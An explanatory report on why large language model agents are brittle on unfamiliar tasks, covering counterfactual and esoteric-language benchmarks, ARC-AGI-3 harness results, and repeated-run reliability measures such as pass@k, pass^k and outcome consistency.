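# Brittleness and reliability in large language models: why agents fail on unfamiliar tasks and how far trial and error helps

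## What brittleness, reliability and an AI agent are

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out whole tasks for users. Brittleness is a sharp fall in their performance when a task differs from familiar material, even in ways that look minor to a person. It matters most in AI agents, systems in which a model uses software tools over many steps, because one early error can spoil every later step. Anyone who wants to depend on an agent needs to know how often it fails and which failures a second try would fix.

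### What a model learns from

A language model starts out as a large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers run it on a huge amount of text (web pages, books, program code), and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions of the next word or piece of a word. Later stages use examples of good answers, as well as practice tasks such as programming exercises. A person or a program scores the model's attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely.

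A model learns regularities from its training material and can combine them, so it can answer a question that nobody has phrased in quite that way before. The more closely a task resembles the training material, the more familiar it is to the model. Outsiders can rarely measure this resemblance, because most developers of leading models do not publish what they trained on. Researchers who see a model fail on an odd-looking task therefore usually infer that the task was unfamiliar. Human intuition about what is familiar to a model is unreliable, since the training material may include thousands of examples of a file format that most people find obscure and almost nothing about how a stiff key feels in a lock.

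The word "brittle" comes from the study of materials. Glass breaks with hardly any bending, while copper stretches and dents first, which gives some warning. Engineers applied the idea to software. A brittle system works acceptably up to some limit and then fails suddenly and badly, whereas a system that degrades gracefully gets slower or less accurate by stages. The standard example is programs that stored the year as two digits. They ran for decades without trouble, but needed urgent repair in the late 1990s because they could not tell 2000 from 1900.

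Software engineers usefully restrict the term "brittle" to programs that fail after a small change that a user could reasonably have expected them to handle. Failure under conditions far outside what a program's makers planned for does not count, since every program fails under some conditions. By this standard, a model is brittle if it solves a problem and then fails on a reworded version of it, but not merely because it cannot solve a very hard problem. Many cases fall in between, and people may disagree about whether the changed task was still the same task.

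### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how dependably it does what it can do, across repeated runs and changed conditions. Most published scores measure capability. They come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading the results, and the main score is usually the average share of tasks solved. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that such an average cannot support a claim about reliability.

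*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that both score 60% on a set of 100 tasks. The first solves the same 60 tasks on every run, while the second has a 60% chance of solving each task. An operator can give the first agent the 60 tasks it solves and leave the other 40 to people, but nobody knows in advance which tasks the second will fail.

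Engineers of aircraft, reactors and conventional software define reliability as the probability that a system will perform its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. To use this definition, an engineer must know what counts as failure, what demands the system will face, and the limits of its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think that none of these is yet established for AI agents. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, it can encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed when it was designed, and the software around it keeps changing.

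They measure four properties instead. Consistency is whether repeated runs under the same conditions give similar results. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how much harm its failures do. Brittleness is a lack of robustness, so it is only one source of unreliability. An agent that fails every time on a certain phrasing is brittle but consistent. An agent can also be unreliable without being brittle, for example if it fails one run in five on ordinary requests.

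Pan and colleagues stay closer to the classical wording but widen "function" to include document retrieval, memory, tools, permissions and human oversight. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The repair goes wrong although no single component seems to have failed. They consider a system to have behaved reliably if it detects a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person, even though it leaves the task undone.

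Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be studied separately from accuracy because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two imperfect models with the same score can fail in very different ways. They grant that a model that never made mistakes would automatically be reliable.

### Agents, harnesses and attempts

A language model on its own takes in text (or images) and returns text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, runs it in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model.

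Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter test with four conditions:

- a loop of reasoning, action and observation, without which the system answers once and stops;
- tools, through which the model can perceive and alter something outside itself;
- management of the context, meaning the text that the model reads at each step;
- at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

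Researchers also use "harness" in an older sense, for the software that runs a benchmark and grades the results. That software evaluates the work from outside, whereas an agent's harness operates while the agent works.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop in detail. The harness first loads the instructions and the list of tools. It then assembles the context, which holds the request and what has happened so far, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. It condenses the context if it has grown too long, and the cycle starts again. The model's weights usually stay fixed throughout, so anything the agent finds out during a task survives only in the context or in files that the harness keeps.

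An attempt is one complete try at a task. It runs from the task's starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its budget, which may be a limit on steps, time or money. An agent that makes an error and corrects it before the attempt ends has still made only one attempt.

### One run, step by step

A flight change makes a convenient example, because researchers have built a test around such requests. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, created a simulated airline with a customer database, thirteen tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. The agent may take at most 30 actions, and an automatic grader then compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. Suppose a customer wants to move a Friday flight to Saturday:

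1. The model reads the request together with the airline's policy. The policy requires a customer ID and a reservation number, so the agent asks for them.
2. The model calls the tool that looks up reservations. The harness runs the query and returns the record, with flights, dates, cabin class and passengers.
3. The model searches Saturday's flights, finds one with free seats, and tells the customer the new time and price. The policy forbids any change before the customer has explicitly agreed.
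4. After the customer's yes, the model calls the tool that changes the booking. The tool returns an error, because the payment method is not in the customer's profile.
5. The model looks up the profile, finds a valid card, checks with the customer and calls the tool again. The booking changes and the agent confirms it.

The last two steps are trial and error on a small scale. The agent acted, and the tool returned an error message that contained enough information to correct the mistake.

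A run like this can break in several places, including where the agent reads the flight data. Rabanser and colleagues describe a flight database that returns the date as 2025-01-15 on Monday and, after an update, as Jan 15, 2025 on Tuesday, with the fields in a new order. An agent that relied on a field's position rather than its meaning could mistake the arrival time for the departure time, and nothing in the database's reply would flag the error.

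A tool may also be briefly out of service. A robust agent waits and tries again, or finds another source. A brittle one may take the error message to mean that no flights exist, give up, or invent the flight details it failed to retrieve.

The policy bars customers from changing basic economy flights, the cheapest class of ticket, but the booking tool does not enforce this rule. If the model overlooks the rule, the tool makes the change and returns what looks like a success. Unlike with the payment error, the model gets no feedback that would prompt it to correct the mistake.

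Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the instructions of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Its success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in a simulated shop, where the rules were mostly common sense, but from 33.2% to 10.8% in a simulated airline, where the rules were more arbitrary. The model had apparently relied largely on common sense in the shop, which did not help with airline rules such as baggage allowances that vary by membership tier. The airline figures are rough because later checks found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and the model is long out of date.

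More recent models handle some of these hazards well. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, dating from early 2024 to mid 2026, by injecting tool faults with a probability of 20% and, separately, by altering data formats. Most models coped with both, at least for the limited range of changes tested. Rewording the request did more damage, though the amount varied widely between models. Changes such as a new date format therefore probably don't cause most failures in current agents.

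### The claim and why it is in dispute

This report examines the claim that language models are weak on unfamiliar material, that this weakness limits how reliable agents can be, and that trial and error recovers only part of the loss.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. Models could be weak on unfamiliar material without much practical harm if most of the work people give agents is routine, or if developers keep widening the training until little remains unfamiliar. Simple arithmetic gives some support to the idea of a cap. If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, it will complete 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. But that calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that errors are never repaired, and the booking run above included a repair. How much trial and error can help depends on whether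 another try would succeed and whether the failure can be detected.

The question is current in December 2026 because the newest models perform so unevenly. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof, produced with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it has passed several independent checks, as Romero reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had covered an AI proof of a weaker relative of the conjecture. Yet when Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, tried 19 models on everyday assistant tasks, the top scorer,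 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 62.5% of single attempts under an all-or-nothing rule. The same model managed 50% at the first attempt on simulated robot tasks that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, designed to defeat the obvious approach. If unfamiliarity were all that mattered, a proof that mathematicians had long failed to find would probably not have come before dependable help with everyday tasks. Perhaps each step of such a proof resembles mathematics in the training text even when the whole does not.

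## Strong on familiar tasks, weak on unfamiliar ones

Researchers test for brittleness by taking a task that a model does well, changing one thing without altering the task's logic, and comparing the scores. If the change would barely slow a person down but the model's score drops sharply, part of the original score probably came from familiarity with the task. Researchers can run this test without seeing the training data, but they must make sure they changed only what they meant to, which is often hard.

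### One sum, changed four ways

Suppose a model reliably answers an easy question: if a baker sells 47 rolls in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, how many does she sell that day? The answer is 72.

The mildest change is to swap the names and numbers. The bakery question might become one about a gardener who plants 38 bulbs on Monday and 46 on Tuesday, for a total of 84. A model that can add should do equally well on both questions, but one that has memorised the bakery question and its answer will do worse on the gardener question.

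A tester can also add an irrelevant fact, for example that five of the afternoon rolls were smaller than usual. Small rolls still count, so the answer remains 72. But almost every number in a school word problem is needed to solve it, and a model that has learned this pattern may subtract the five and answer 67.

A tester can go further by reversing or replacing a convention, for example by asking for 47 plus 25 and stating that all the numbers are in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and the second column from the right stands for nines instead of tens. In the right-hand column, 7 plus 5 makes twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so the model should write 3 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 4 plus 2 plus the carried 1 makes 7, so the answer is 73. The method is ordinary column addition with nine in place of ten, but a model that adds in base ten as usual will answer 72,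 which is one too low.

Finally, the tester can replace a common tool or language with a rare equivalent. A Python program that reads two numbers and prints their sum takes one line. The language Brainfuck has only eight commands, a row of memory cells, and a pointer to the current cell. The commands move the pointer left or right, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat a stretch of code until the current cell reaches zero. To add two numbers in neighbouring cells, the program repeatedly subtracts one from the second cell and adds one to the first until the second reaches zero.

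Before that, the program has to get the numbers into the cells. The input 47 arrives as the characters 4 and 7, which a computer stores as the codes 52 and 55. The program must subtract 48 from each, multiply the first by ten through repeated addition, and add the second. To print the answer, it must do all this in reverse. The sum is the same, but the program is much more work to write, which complicates the comparison with Python.

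### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested language models on eleven tasks, each in a usual version and a version with altered conventions. The altered versions included addition in bases other than ten, programs in a variant of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, then the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

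All the models did substantially worse on the altered versions, though mostly better than chance. Wu and colleagues also used a simple question to check whether the model had understood the new convention. For base nine, they could ask which number follows 28 (the answer is 30). GPT-4 usually passed this check and still did worse on the task, so it had not simply misread the instructions. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the findings as evidence of some abstract ability, mixed with narrow procedures that do not transfer easily.

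Because language models are trained to predict text, McCoy and colleagues, in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), expected them to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. One of their tests used a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although decoding takes the same steps in both cases. McCoy and colleagues still found it remarkable that a next-word predictor could decode such ciphers at all.

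*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested how new numbers and irrelevant facts affect models' scores on math problems. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and values. Across 25 models, scores varied noticeably from one version to the next and fell when only the numbers changed. Adding one irrelevant statement lowered scores far more, by up to 65%.

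These results come from models that are two or three years old, and the figures do not apply to current ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. A model at that level is unlikely to fail a problem because a baker in it has been changed to a gardener. Whether it would ignore irrelevant details is less certain, since mathematicians usually leave them out of their problems.

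Agents still struggle with altered tasks in 2026, as Rabanser and colleagues showed with reworded requests and Xie and colleagues showed with simulated robot tasks. In both the robot tasks and base-nine addition, a habit that normally works leads to the wrong result.

### Rare programming languages

The most thorough recent tests of this kind use programming languages, because a tester can pose the same problem in a common language and a rare one and have a computer grade both. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest series of increasing values in a list, adjacent or not. The models had to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which hobbyists design as jokes or puzzles. The five are Brainfuck; Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks carry meaning; Befunge-98, whose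 programs are laid out on a grid and can run in any direction; Unlambda, which builds everything out of functions; and Shakespeare, whose programs read like the script of a play.

Sharma and Chopra estimated how familiar each language was by counting the projects tagged with its name on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. Developers also have little commercial reason to train models on the last two.

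The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, although the prompt included the language's documentation. GPT-5.4 reached that score in Befunge-98, with up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter, the program that runs the code. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

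Examples had helped more in an earlier test. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a few closely related solved problems raised accuracy in one language, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth is a heavily abbreviated relative of Python, and an example probably helps most when the model can connect it to something it has already learned.

The errors differed by language too. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 often wrote valid programs that computed the wrong thing, for instance because the pointer was off by one cell. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before running. Many of its Whitespace programs contained visible characters, which the interpreter rejects.

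Agents built on the strongest models did far better in the same languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents the 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents could run code as often as they liked, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three solutions per problem. GPT-5.4, which had scored at most 11.2% in any of these languages, now solved 99.7% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. On a standard test of repairing Python projects, the same six agents had scored within 6.6 points of one another.

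In March, the EsoLang-Bench website listed 13.8% as the best result for an agent in Brainfuck. A few months later, GPT-5.4 scored 98.8%. The difference shows how much a score can depend on the details of the setup.

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and the agents did it without being told to. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of correct Brainfuck. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse routines for arithmetic and printing, so it no longer had to track the pointer itself.

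When Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as those in Python, apart from a moderate drop for Opus 4.6 in Rust, so the agents needed a familiar language to work in but not Python in particular.

Sharma and colleagues described the strategy in writing to a weaker agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it still solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, the same number as before. With a small library of working Python helper code, it solved 64. The same library raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 4 to 7.

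Agents remained weak in the rare language whenever they had to write it by hand, but this made little difference to the final score if they could translate the task into something familiar and check the result. This matters because companies often use configuration formats and in-house languages that no public text describes. A model may handle these well if it can run what it writes and see the result, but badly if it has to work from the manual alone.

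### Harder tasks, leaked answers and faulty questions

A model's score can drop on an altered task for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The altered questions may be harder or contain mistakes, or the original questions may have leaked into the training data.

To rule out greater difficulty, a tester needs two versions of a task that take the same amount of work. McCoy and colleagues came close with their cipher, since likely and unlikely messages need identical letter shifts. Base-nine addition is a reasonable match for base ten, although a model that passes the comprehension check may still find the sum harder. Brainfuck is a poor match for Python. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the esoteric languages are hard by design as well as rare. The perfect Python scores show that the models could find the algorithms, but not how much of the 89-point gap comes from the languages' rarity and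 how much from their awkwardness.

The agents' results offer some evidence that awkwardness mattered more than rarity when an interpreter was available. Agents did far better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, even though Whitespace is much rarer, with 125 tagged projects against 2,028. GPT-5.4 mini solved 88.8% of the problems in Whitespace and 6.3% in Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 solved 81.3% and 5%. Without an interpreter, rarity may well have been decisive, since all five models scored zero in Whitespace.

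Leakage inflates a model's score on the original version of a test, because the model has seen the questions and answers during training. The model will then look worse on any new question. The remedy is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and keep them private. Researchers did this for GSM8K with a set called GSM1k, and some models scored up to 8% lower on it, as Sharma and Chopra recount. That drop is noticeable but small compared with the one caused by a single irrelevant sentence. If a model does well on new ordinary questions and badly on new altered ones, leaked answers cannot explain the difference.

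A model can also become familiar with a kind of test question without seeing any questions from the test itself. A developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train on the correct solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, believes that this happened with its first two tests, by accident or by design. In those puzzles a model sees small grids of numbers that stand for colours. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

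Faulty questions are the most mundane explanation and a common one, as the airline tasks in τ-bench showed. Altering a question can introduce new faults, because a fact that the tester considers irrelevant may affect the answer. If the question said that five of the baker's rolls had come back burnt, some careful readers would subtract them. Testers can catch most such faults by having several people answer the altered questions independently, or by running a known correct solution. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score as an agent provided a similar check, since it showed that almost all the esoteric-language problems had a solution that the grader would accept.

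### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation designed its third test, ARC-AGI-3, with most of these objections in mind, so its results are strong evidence. The test consists of 135 small puzzle games, with no instructions on what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player has to try things to work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones in new ways.

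The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that general knowledge is of little use. The designers also tried to keep each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. As a rough check, they considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them completed on first sight. This screens out faulty games and limits the difficulty. To guard against leakage, the foundation published 25 relatively easy games and kept back 110 harder ones with different mechanics. It tests commercial models on 55 of these and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

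Agents score higher when they finish a level in fewer actions. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for unusually quick solutions. An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%. The harness stops the agent once it has used five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that finishes the first three in the typical human number of actions and then gets stuck scores 40%.

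A model can make some progress and still score near zero. An agent that finished the first level of every such game at the slowest permitted pace would score about 0.3%. The results at the launch in March 2026 were still very poor. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.1%.

At that point, ARC-AGI-3 looked like strong evidence that models cannot handle truly new tasks. The foundation later studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%, and attributed the low scores to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

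OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) offered a different diagnosis. OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before they act. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old material, used compaction, in which the model summarises what has happened so far. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

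OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups, both on games that the foundation has not published. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup uses the developer's own tools for keeping reasoning and condensing long records. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds its standard score and the figures for Google's and Anthropic's latest models:

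| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score given |

Both setups use the same kind of unfamiliar games, and the adapted one contains no hints about them, so unfamiliar rules cannot explain why GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points lower in the standard setup. A more likely cause is poor note-taking over a long game, because the model has to decide at every turn what to write down and loses whatever it leaves out.

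The results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts, support the same conclusion. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. Perhaps it did better with reasoning off than at low effort because a model without private reasoning puts more of its working into the notes that the harness keeps. In the adapted setup, effort made little difference. Even with reasoning off, the model scored 96.7%, well above the best standard result, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also notes.

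ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which setup is fairer. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage with the minimal interface, which also lets testers compare different companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI argues that testers should run models the way people actually use them. The adapted result is better evidence of whether unfamiliar rules defeat current models. But the standard result may reveal a different kind of brittleness. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their past reasoning, and they do much worse in a harness that removes it. Someone who builds an agent around such a model could lose a lot of performance because of a setting that seems minor.

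The designers of a harness written specially for the games may have put some of the solution into it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they reached 99% on the public games in July, when the best official score on the unpublished ones was 7.8%. The public games are easier, and designers can study them, so this result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games than the official results are. But it suggests that the models of that summer were capable of much more than their official scores implied.

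Smaller models have improved as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system entered in the foundation's competition, which ran on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agent tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It did no training on the test games, so it could learn about each game only by playing it.

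In its notes on a game with extendable mechanisms, GPT-6 Astra used shorthand to record the current level, the length of each mechanism and the planned order of changes. In a separate trial, where it could also run its own code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote programs to find a route, then to handle combat, then to predict the guards' patrols, and a script to compare its predictions with what it saw. As with the esoteric languages, the agent turned something new into a familiar form, in this case rules and programs.

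The rapid improvement suggests that developers may have trained their models on similar games, and outsiders cannot rule this out. A model could not have succeeded by memorising the published games, because the unpublished ones are designed to be different. But months of practice on thousands of invented puzzle games could make the whole genre familiar, as apparently happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles. Even then, the models would have learned a general method for working out the rules of a new game, which is much more than recalling answers.

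It is less clear how far the result extends beyond games. ARC Prize points out that its games are fully predictable, with fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but considered its robustness unknown. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer.

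ARC-AGI-3 also includes almost no tasks that look familiar but break the usual pattern, as base-nine sums and the robot tasks do. Its games resemble nothing in particular, so a model has few habits to fall back on. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games and 50% on the robot tasks. The tests differ in many ways, so these scores are not directly comparable, but they fit the idea that a misleadingly familiar task can now cause more trouble than a plainly new one.

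### Do people show the same gap?

People also do worse when a task loses its familiar setting. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the A alone or the A and the 4, but the correct choice is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Later psychologists replaced the letters and numbers with drinks and ages, and the rule with a minimum age for drinking beer. Most people then correctly check the beer drinker and the underage customer, although the logic is the same.

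The claim that people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Many testers failed. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on harder games in the standard setup, so it probably did better than the average person even in that setup. In the adapted setup, at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

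These comparisons weaken the case that only machines fail on unfamiliar tasks. People and models differ more in which changes cause them trouble. Hardly anyone who can add 47 and 25 would subtract five rolls because they were small, yet several leading models of 2024 made mistakes like that. People do make mistakes when adding in base nine, but someone who understands the rule can usually get the right answer by going slowly and checking each column. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pass the comprehension check and still get the task wrong, even when they had it reason step by step.

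## Measuring reliability with repeated runs

An agent that changes a flight correctly today may fail on the same request tomorrow. Running each task once cannot reveal this, however many tasks the test contains. Testers therefore have the agent try each task several times from the same starting state, then look at both the total number of successes and how they are distributed across tasks.

### Two agents at 60%

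The two agents described earlier both average 60% on 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 60 tasks, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task. Nobody could tell them apart after a single run of the test.

Two measures distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one when both repeat the tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all *k*. For the steady agent both are 60%, because another attempt never changes its result. The erratic agent fails a given task *k* times in a row with probability 0.4ᵏ, so its pass@k is 1 − 0.4ᵏ. Its pass^k is 0.6ᵏ, the probability that it succeeds *k* times in a row.

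| Attempts per task (*k*) | Steady agent, both measures | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |

After ten attempts, the erratic agent has solved practically every task at least once and almost none of them every time.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues and pass^k to τ-bench, the customer-service test from 2024. Chen and colleagues were evaluating models that write code, where a single success is enough because a programmer can run ten candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that works. A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request for many customers, and each customer sees only one attempt, so no one can pick a successful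 attempt from several.

Because an agent's true chance of success on a task is unknown, testers estimate pass^k by running the task *n* times and calculating what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain no failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 80% would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. To estimate pass@3, testers calculate the share of groups with at least one success, which is 100% in this example. The score for the whole test is the average of the estimates for its tasks.

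When testers run each task exactly *k* times, pass^k is the share of tasks the agent solved every time, and 100% minus pass@k is the share it failed every time. The difference between pass@k and pass^k is the share with mixed results. This share grows with *k* because each extra attempt is another chance for a result to differ from the earlier ones, so the difference after ten attempts is not comparable with the difference after three.

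### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, called outcome consistency. They score each task on how uniform its results are, using the formula (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. They then average the scores over all tasks.

With five runs per task, the calculation goes as follows:

- three successes: *p* = 0.6, and (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04;
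- four successes: *p* = 0.8, and (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36;
- five successes: *p* = 1, and (2 − 1)² = 1.

A single failure in five runs thus lowers the score from 1 to 0.36. The formula treats successes and failures alike, so a single success in five runs also scores 0.36, and an agent that fails every task on every run scores a perfect 1. Outcome consistency therefore means little without the average success rate.

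With only five runs per task, chance also inflates the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but some of its tasks will split four to one or five to nothing by luck, so its measured score will average 0.2. For the same reason, the erratic agent's measured score would average about 0.23, although its true score is 0.04.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues applied this measure and eleven others to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran 165 questions, at three levels of difficulty, from the GAIA benchmark, which requires a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps. They also used the τ-bench benchmark, but only the 26 airline tasks in which an earlier check had found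 no errors.

Each agent ran every task five times with nothing changed. It also ran every task with five rewordings of the request, which GPT-4o wrote to keep the same meaning, and ran the tasks with the tool faults and format changes described earlier.

The repeated runs used a temperature of zero wherever a model allowed it. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each word, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. The results still varied. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests a server is processing at once, and a tiny difference early in a run can lead to a different word and then a different action.

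Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. The amount of computing they used on the same task also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, which makes their costs hard to predict.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. The formula may also explain the result, since a weak model gets full marks for consistency on every task it fails in all five runs.

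The study measured robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. Most models scored close to 1 with faulty tools and changed formats. They differed most on reworded requests, where the latest models generally showed only modest improvements. Perhaps agents handle faulty tools better because a faulty tool returns an error message, whereas an agent that misreads a request may get no sign that anything is wrong.

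#### Do agents know when they have failed?

After each task, the agent also rated its confidence that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence.

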